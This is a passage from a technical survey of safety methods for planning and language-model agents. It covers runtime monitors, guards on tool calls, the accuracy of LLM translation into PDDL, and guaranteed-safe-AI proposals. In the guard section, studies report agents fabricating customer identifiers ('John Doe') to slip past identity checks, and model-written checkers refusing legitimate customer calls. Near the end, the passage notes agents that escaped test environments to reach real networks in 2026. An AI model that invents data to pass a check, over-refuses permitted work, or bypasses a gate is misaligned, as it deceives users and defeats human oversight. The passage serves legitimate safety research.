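The earlier method surprisingly fails to prevent harm from single actions, which it was designed to prevent. According to Srivastava and colleagues, it fails because it allows each state only a fraction 1 − γ of the total slack, where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. In one small test, the robot could avoid harm by wrapping the box, which required 5 units of slack. The total slack was 5, but with γ = 0.99 each state's share was only 0.05, so the robot could not wrap the box. The new method can use all the slack at once. Half of the table is therefore evidence about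 how the methods divide the slack more than about learning from feedback.

With only 15% slack, the new method found no acceptable policy for box-pushing. Its limits on harm are also only as accurate as the learned machine. The machine receives only a few state features that people chose in advance, such as whether there is a puddle, whether pedestrians are nearby and whether the car is driving fast.

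### Changing the environment

If an agent can't represent a harm, people may be able to make the harm impossible. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The agent shows a person some sample runs, and the person estimates the harm and considers possible changes to the surroundings. The value of a change is

harm before − harm after − cost of the change.

The person tries the most valuable change and the agent plans again, and they repeat this until the harm is tolerable or no remaining change is worthwhile. In box-pushing, harm carried a penalty of 5. Each unit of the rug's area subtracted 0.4 from the value of removing the rug and 0.2 from the value of covering it with a protective sheet. If the robot's route incurs one penalty and the rug has an area of four units, removing it is worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 and covering it is worth 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, so the person covers it.

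After at most five sample runs, this method found a change that prevented all harm in box-pushing. To do the same in a driving problem with potholes, it needed ten sample runs and had to consider every possible change. When it could test only four changes, it reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

The agent doesn't need a fluent for rugs because the person supplies that knowledge. The method never makes the harm worse by the person's estimate, and the agent can still complete its task within its slack. But the method may not reduce the harm to a tolerable level, and a change that helps with one task may interfere with another task or another agent.

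On the server, an administrator could make every backup a full copy, which would protect the data from broken links without changing the agent's model. For the legal hold, the administrator could remove the agent's permission to delete logs on the legal department's list. Some of the agent's deletions would then fail for a reason its model cannot represent, but the logs would survive.

### Repairing the model after a surprise

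An agent can also detect that its model is wrong by comparing the predicted results of its plan with what it observes. In *Learning to Operate in an Open World by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023), if the difference is too large, the agent searches for a small change to the model that would have predicted the observations better, such as a different value for gravity.

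They tested this on CartPole, a standard problem in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and reported that the agent adapted very quickly to one class of changes in the environment. The repairs are easy to interpret because each changes a named quantity. HYDRA, a larger system from the same research group, applies the approach to a harder version of CartPole, a game similar to Angry Birds, and a task in Minecraft.

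Suppose such an agent deletes a log whose backup is a link. It predicts {copied, key} but observes {key}. The smallest repair is to add `copied` to the delete list of the `delete` action. This explains the observation, but the agent now believes that deleting a log always destroys its backup. If it then sees someone delete a log that has a full copy, it will see the backup survive, so the repaired model is wrong too.

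No fixed list of effects fits both observations, so the right repair is to add a fluent for links. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a robot planner that invents its own predicates. It defines when the resulting model is sound and complete, but notes that such abstractions usually lose information. A program like this might discover links, because they affect whether the backup survives. But a legal hold doesn't affect anything the agent observes, so no wrong prediction would prompt the agent to invent a fluent for it.

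Repairing the model also depends on whether the agent can recover from the failure that reveals the missing effect. The agent can start again after a failure in CartPole or a video game, but on the server it discovers the missing effect only when the data is lost.

### Checking each step at run time

A runtime monitor compares the world with the model while the system is operating and can intervene as soon as they differ. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) does this for systems that combine software with physical motion, such as cars. It starts with a model already proved safe and derives a condition that a program can check at each step. The derivation is itself a proof, so the condition is correct for that model. If a step violates the condition, a fallback such as emergency braking takes over.

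For a simple example, take a tank that holds m litres and currently contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and it obeys the rule f ≤ (m − x)/ε. In the model, the tank can't overflow before the next decision. After t seconds, the monitor measures the new level x′ and checks that

f ≤ (m − x)/ε, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and x′ = x + f·t.

If all three conditions hold, the model allows the real step, and the safety proof covers it. If every step so far has passed, the tank has not overflowed at any measurement. The monitor checks each step as it happens instead of assuming that the model covers everything the world might do. The proof applies to the real tank only for the steps the monitor has checked, and only if its measurements are accurate.

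Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 98, and the controller sets the flow once a second. It chooses an inflow of 2 litres per second, but an unmodelled pipe adds another 3. The level would reach 103 litres by the next measurement, so the tank overflows before the monitor can detect the violation. Mitsch and Platzer add a check that allows for disturbances up to a stated limit. If the limit is 3 litres per second, the controller has to drain the tank at 1 litre per second or faster. This restores the guarantee, provided that the limit is right and the fallback is safe.

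On the server, a monitor can compare the state after each action with the state that the transition rule predicts, but this helps with only some faults.

| Fault | When the monitor notices | Can the fallback save the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting a key empties the backup folder | after `request_key`, before `delete` | yes, the agent can make another copy |
| The backup is a link to the log | after `delete` | no, the data is gone |
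| The disk is full, but `copy` reports success | never, if the monitor relies on that report | no |
| The log is under an unmodelled legal hold | never | no |

In the link case, the first violation is also the loss. Comparing the backup with the log before the deletion would reveal the full disk, but measuring the model's fluents would not reveal the hold, because they all have the values the model predicts.

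Engineers can sometimes make a violation detectable before the irreversible step. For example, `delete` could move the log to a trash folder and erase it 30 days later. Moving the log breaks a link to its old location, so a monitor that tries to open the backup detects the fault, and the fallback can move the log back. The monitor still can't detect a legal hold, but the legal department has a month to notice that the log is missing.

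## Language-model agents and proposals for guaranteed safe AI

People wrote most of the action models in the previous sections, and programs learned the rest from recorded runs. A language model can write an action model in seconds from a description in ordinary English. It can also act as the agent, choosing commands one at a time without first searching for a plan.

Some systems combine language models with formal methods by having the language model write a planning problem in PDDL, which an ordinary planner then solves. In others, the language model translates a plan into a formal model and the requirements into temporal logic, and a model checker tests whether the formal model satisfies them. When the language model acts directly, a program called a guard can check each command, or "tool call", against a list of preconditions before it runs.

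### Writing the planning problem

A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the actions by their preconditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Most studies supply a correct domain file and ask the language model to write only the problem file. Their error rates therefore do not measure how well language models write preconditions and effects.

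*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files in three domains, where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text would not show whether two files are equivalent. Instead, a program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds whatever the goal implies but leaves unstated, and tests whether the two graphs match apart from object names.

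Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B did best on that last measure, at 34.2%, after training on the benchmark's examples. All the models tested date from 2024. Many of their errors came from not following the supplied domain file. The models kept adding object types, which other versions of these puzzles use but the supplied ones do not, and accuracy rose considerably when the added types were not counted as errors.

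In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and formal methods, and call this translation step the bottleneck. They cite the range from 24.8% to 34.2%, but rate its certainty Very Low because it rests on one study with methodological limitations in a narrow domain. Very Low is the bottom grade on GRADE, a scale from medicine, and means that the true figure is likely to be substantially different.

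Newer figures do vary a great deal, partly because the tasks and the marking vary.

| Study and model | What the model wrote | Accepted by the tools | Result of a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o | problem file | 94.4% solvable | 24.8% equivalent to the reference |
| Rosa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, Planetarium tasks | problem file, with one example and up to two repairs | 58.3% | 41.7% equivalent |
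| Rosa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, tasks with time or numbers | the same | 73.3% | 6.7% matched the reference |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B after training | problem file, with repairs | 80.7% of valid files solvable | 81.2% led to similar plans |
| Balyo and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | goal only | not given | 96% correct |

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a generated problem file only if it passed a syntax check and a comparison with the domain file, a planner solved it, a validator confirmed the plan, and a second call to the language model found no mismatch with the description. On the Planetarium tasks, 12 of the 35 accepted files still failed the equivalence test. The 6.7% is harder to interpret, because a file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description. In further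 runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, acceptance was also often high, while agreement with the reference varied more.

Translating only the goals is easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on informal requests written by video game testers, and each model was more than 92% correct. The agent's maintenance job on the server resembles this task if an engineer has already written and checked the action model.

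*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, which has about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains. Before training, only 9.7% of the valid PDDL files from Llama 3.1 8B had a solution. Training on the benchmark raised this to 80.1%, and repairs guided by the planner's error messages added only 0.6 points. The study doesn't test whether the files are equivalent to the reference files. Its closest measure is whether they lead to similar plans. The reported score on this measure is 81.2%, but the stated definition would limit it to about 69%, so the reported score probably leaves out files that were not valid PDDL. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, wrote plans directly instead of PDDL, so their scores don't measure how well they translate problems into PDDL.

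Few tests cover the action descriptions themselves. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a 23-domain benchmark in which the language model writes both the domain and problem files, and a simulator runs the resulting plan. This is a sensible test of whether plans work, but it would pass a domain file that wrongly makes a backup a precondition of `delete`. Such a file under-approximates what the agent can do, so its plans all work but it can't show that the log is safe.

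### How a valid file gives false assurance

Suppose the real server checks for a key, but not a backup, before deleting a file. A user asks a language model to formalise the situation and prove that the agent can't lose the data. The model describes all three actions correctly. It defines the forbidden condition as `log`, `copied` and `key` all being false, perhaps because the user spoke of being "left with nothing".

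The file is valid PDDL, and its forbidden condition is unreachable. Deleting the log requires a key, and no action removes the key, so the formula `log ∨ key` describes an inductive set that excludes the state { }. A verified checker would accept the certificate. On the server, however, `request_key` followed by `delete` leads to {key}, and the data is gone. The proof is correct, but it only rules out states with neither the log nor the key. Without the extra condition in the specification, the analysis would have correctly warned that the log could be deleted.

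The tools would not reveal this mistake, because a forbidden condition that is too narrow, or a missing action, makes the proof succeed. By contrast, a syntax error stops the parser, and a missing fact often makes the planner fail, which prompts someone to look for the cause.

Automatic repair can make matters worse. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a delivery problem, the language model omitted a road between two places. The planner found no route, the error message identified the gap, and the language model added the road. That correction is right if the description mentions the road, but the planner would also accept an invented road, because its only test is whether a plan exists. In a safety proof, the desired result is that no plan exists. A loop that edited the file until a plan appeared would invent ways to lose the log, and one that edited it until no plan remained would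 hide real ways to lose it.

Rosa and colleagues measured a milder version of this. In three domains from another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, 66.7% of first drafts matched the reference when the model had no example to follow, and 56.7% did after repair. Their language-model critic was meant to catch errors of meaning, but it agreed with a human judge in only 13 of 24 cases, accepting three unfaithful files and rejecting eight faithful ones. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the critic can't certify that a file is faithful.

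Translating a plan for a model checker has the same weakness. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans in English and asked whether each was valid. In one condition, the language model wrote a state machine and a temporal-logic formula for the model checker NuSMV. In the other, it judged the plan itself.

| Model | Accuracy with the model checker | No usable answer | Accuracy of its own opinion |
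|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The accuracy figures for the model checker exclude cases with no usable answer, and counting those as wrong would lower GPT-5's figure to about 89%. So the formal method made both models less accurate on this task, and some of GPT-5's state machines passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal method because an opinion comes with no guarantee. This is a fair point about the checking, which a person can repeat and inspect, but the guarantee covers only the state machine. Whether the state machine matches the plan still depends on the language model's judgement.

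A person can inspect a short specification more easily than a long plan, which is the best argument for the approach. In the example above, someone who reads the forbidden condition aloud may well ask why it mentions the key. The translation tool can also generate test cases. If it lists the states that count as a loss and those that don't, the user will see {key} in the wrong list.

### Guards on tool calls

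A guard sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls `delete` on a file, the guard looks up the current state, checks the preconditions, and either passes the call on or refuses it and returns a reason. The delete-command wrapper described earlier is one such guard.

Blocking a call removes a transition, so it can't make a previously unreachable forbidden state reachable, but it may make the goal unreachable. On the server, if a call is refused because `copied` is false, the obvious remedy is to run `copy`. If the agent has already ejected the backup disk, there is no remedy and the task fails. Whether the agent can still complete its task under a guard therefore depends on whether a safe route remains and whether the agent finds it.

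Dantas and colleagues highlight *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study in which this seemed to go badly. It tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, with a language model playing the customer. The agents had to verify the customer's identity, get confirmation before irreversible changes, and use only genuine identifiers. The guard was another call to the same language model. One version of the guard applied general rules of good practice, and the other also had the company's policy. The policy version caught up to 94% of non-compliant calls, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully.

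The study's own results don't support the review's interpretation that this is a drawback of blocking. The review describes agents that turn to other unsafe routes once the guard stops them. The table gives percentages of tasks.

| Model and setting | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, general guard | Safe success, policy guard | All successes, no guard | All successes, policy guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
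| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 28.7 | 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Safe success was almost zero without a guard, and the policy guard never lowered it. The main violation, inventing a customer's details, was also common without a guard. In one case the customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted these details and opened an account. Refusals alone did little to reduce success. Among the episodes with a guard, 21.3% succeeded when nothing went wrong, and 18.7% succeeded when the guard had refused at least one call but the tools had returned no errors.

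The 94% figure also needs careful reading. Nearly all the successful tasks in the shop still involved a violation, so the guard must have missed many of the violations that the later audit found. The guard let a call through after three refusals in a row, but this happened in only 28 episodes, too few to explain the gap. In the study, two small open-weight models did badly at these tasks, and adding a guard made of the same model didn't fix this. The versions with a guard, which also had a separate planning step, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The review rates its claim that enforcement reduces safe success Very Low, and the table suggests that even this rating is too high.

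To catch invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a guard in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. A program can test this precondition exactly, whereas a language model has to judge whether the name looks plausible. The guard would have stopped the search for John Doe.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against users who try to manipulate them, shows that outcomes vary greatly with the guard used. Tool-Guard blocked 109 of the 1,541 data-changing calls it checked, and the agent still reached the correct safe state in 91.7% of the episodes with a block. A stricter, checklist-based guard blocked 32.2% of calls. In 101 legitimate episodes it never approved a call that the user had authorised, and 100 of those episodes failed. Tool-Guard's 91.7% isn't directly comparable with Sah and colleagues' safe success rate, because when a user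 is attempting fraud, the safe state may be one in which nothing has changed.

Guards written by language models are likely to be too strict. *TACT-Bench* doesn't examine this, but *VerifierBench* (2026) does. Five of its model-written checkers, all for banking tasks, rejected legitimate behaviour 45 times. Three of them refused calls that the customer was entitled to make, apparently because they were written as if only the assistant made calls. The other two refused a harmless request to read a customer's dispute history. The language models had also written tests for their checkers, but the tests left out the same cases.

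Besides refusing a call, a guard can steer the agent to a permitted one. According to Dantas and colleagues, a system called Agent-C does this by checking rules about the order of actions while the language model is still generating the call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The review also rates the evidence for such full compliance Very Low, but the result fits the server example, where the action model contains exactly the information the agent needs after a refusal, namely the missing precondition, `copied`, and an action that adds it.

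All these guards check only one call or a short sequence of calls at a time. Some calls, like ejecting the backup disk, are harmless when made but leave no safe way to finish the task. Detecting them still requires a search through the action model.

### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use the same foundations to make much more powerful systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

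In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the most ambitious reason for the approach. They argue that testing may not reveal what a system cleverer than its testers can do, but no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They also extend the reasoning behind unsolvability certificates from planners to AI in general. A powerful, untrusted system can search for the proof because a small, trusted program can check it.

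The argument has four premises, of which the last often goes unstated:

1. The world model covers every way in which the system's outputs can cause the harms in question.
2. Every outcome that people would count as such a harm violates the specification.
3. For each output it approves, the verifier has a correct proof that the specification holds in the world model.
4. Only approved outputs reach the world.

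If all four are true, the system causes none of those harms. When the specification is yes-or-no, this reasoning is the simulation argument used for action models, with the forbidden condition as the specification.

The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the world model implies that the chance of harm is at most ε, and suppose there is at most a δ chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Harm can then occur only if the model is wrong in such a way or if the unlikely event happens even though the model is correct, so its probability is at most δ + ε. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%. More computing power or a better proof can reduce ε, but reducing δ requires evidence about the world.

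### Whether the world model can cover the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, and that physical systems don't come with a list of the rules they obey. Engineers can prove that a program sorts a list because the program and the list are formal objects. To prove that an AI system won't help to cause a pandemic, they would need a model of human biology and behaviour, and detailed measurements of the present state of both. Dickson doubts that either will be available in time, even with help from AI. The objection still applies now that language models are useful for writing proofs, as with Traytel's theorem about planning certificates, because the missing part is knowledge of the world.

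The proponents agree that the guarantee is relative to the world model. Their main answer is that the model can be conservative, meaning that it includes everything that might happen without having to predict what will. Engineers can prove that a bridge will stand without forecasting its traffic if they assume a load that no real traffic exceeds. Similarly, a model of the server can allow outsiders to change `key` at any moment without including any information about who they are.

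Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a difficulty that goes deeper than missing data. Many theorems about learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Under this assumption, learning works well. Suppose the learner predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses, and the true one, P, has weight w. The mixture M then gives any sequence of observations x a probability of at least w·P(x), so

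−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side measures the learner's total prediction error in bits. However long the sequence, the learner loses at most log₂(1/w) bits compared with someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start, where w is that hypothesis's initial weight. If that weight was one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits.

Without realizability, this bound no longer holds. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses: that heads comes up one third of the time, or that it comes up two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by around 100, so the learner gives odds of about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for one of two false hypotheses. If the tossing continues, the learner will eventually become just as certain of the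 other.

Realizability, the assumption that one of an agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, can't hold in full for an agent inside the world it reasons about. A complete model of the world would have to include the computer that stores the model, and so every detail of the model itself. The agent therefore has to use hypotheses that leave out part of the world.

A conservative model avoids part of this problem. Its transitions only have to cover the world's transitions, T(W) ⊆ T(M), and a small model can do that without describing the world exactly. The server has billions of bits on its disks, but three fluents are enough to prove that the log survives, provided that nothing removes the log or the backup in a way the model doesn't allow. Similarly, a learner that assumes only that the chance of heads is between one third and two thirds is right about the fair coin, but its predictions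 are weaker.

Yet the inclusion T(W) ⊆ T(M) is still an assumption about the world that observation can't establish. Making the model more permissive makes the assumption more likely to hold but the proof harder. The approach works where a model can be permissive enough for the inclusion to hold and still restrictive enough for a proof to succeed. Many such models seem to exist for a server whose storage doesn't permit deletion, but nobody has shown that any exists for the effects of a persuasive essay on its readers.

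Proponents can also point to runtime checks like ModelPlex's, but these help only if a departure from the world model is visible before the damage occurs and a safe fallback exists.

### Whether people can specify harm

One objection to the second premise is that nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. The dispute about the server's log concerned a single file, yet describing the harm required `copied`, then links, then legal holds. The studies of PDDL and temporal logic also show that a language model's translation of a requirement may be valid and still mean something else, so people still have to check what the AI helps write.

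The usual reply is to specify less. A guarantee that a power station's controller keeps the voltage within limits doesn't need a theory of human welfare, because engineers already know the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of specifications, from narrow rules for one application to attempts to capture harm in general. The narrow rules are clearly feasible, but they also guarantee less. A controller that keeps the voltage within limits might still cut off a hospital to do so, unless the specification also forbids that.

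Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about superintelligence relies on the fact that no system can do what is impossible, but the proof shows only that violating the specification is impossible in the model. Under a narrow specification, a very capable system pursuing a goal has more ways than a weak one to cause harms the specification doesn't cover. As systems become more capable, the case for using proofs instead of tests therefore gets stronger, but more also depends on the first two premises.

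### Whether the verifier and the gate can do their part

Verification can take a lot of computation even for small models, and methods for verifying neural networks that choose actions have worked only on networks far smaller than a large language model.

One answer is to leave the large network unverified and check what it produces. If a language model proposes a schedule for a delivery fleet, the verifier needs a proof about the schedule, and that proof may be short. Another answer, which Tegmark and Omohundro favour, is to extract what a network has learned into an ordinary program, then verify the program. The first seems much more practical today because plan validators and certificate checkers already work this way. These checkers need verification too, as the bug in Helve showed.

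Checking outputs makes the fourth premise essential, because the proof gives no protection if the system can bypass the gate. The agents that reached real networks from closed test environments in 2026 did not need to defeat a proof. The gate also blocks useful outputs that the verifier can't prove safe, and people under pressure to finish a task may switch it off. A system that must keep acting, such as a power grid controller, also needs actions it can take while it waits for a proof.

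These considerations point to limited domains, where the model is small, engineers already have specifications, and the system has few outputs. The largest public attempt has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under Dalrymple's direction. In ARIA's 2024 plan, one part of the programme would develop the mathematical languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI systems to help build the models and find the proofs. A third would test the result in applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, with the aim of building a "gatekeeper" that checks another AI system's decisions before they take effect.

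Such a trial could supply evidence that the argument itself can't. Operators of an energy network can record how often real events fall outside the bounds of their world model and how many good decisions the gatekeeper blocks. The first figure is evidence about δ for that network, at least for departures common enough to appear in the records. Neither figure would apply to a system with different outputs. Its designers would need a new world model and new evidence that the model covers what the system can do.
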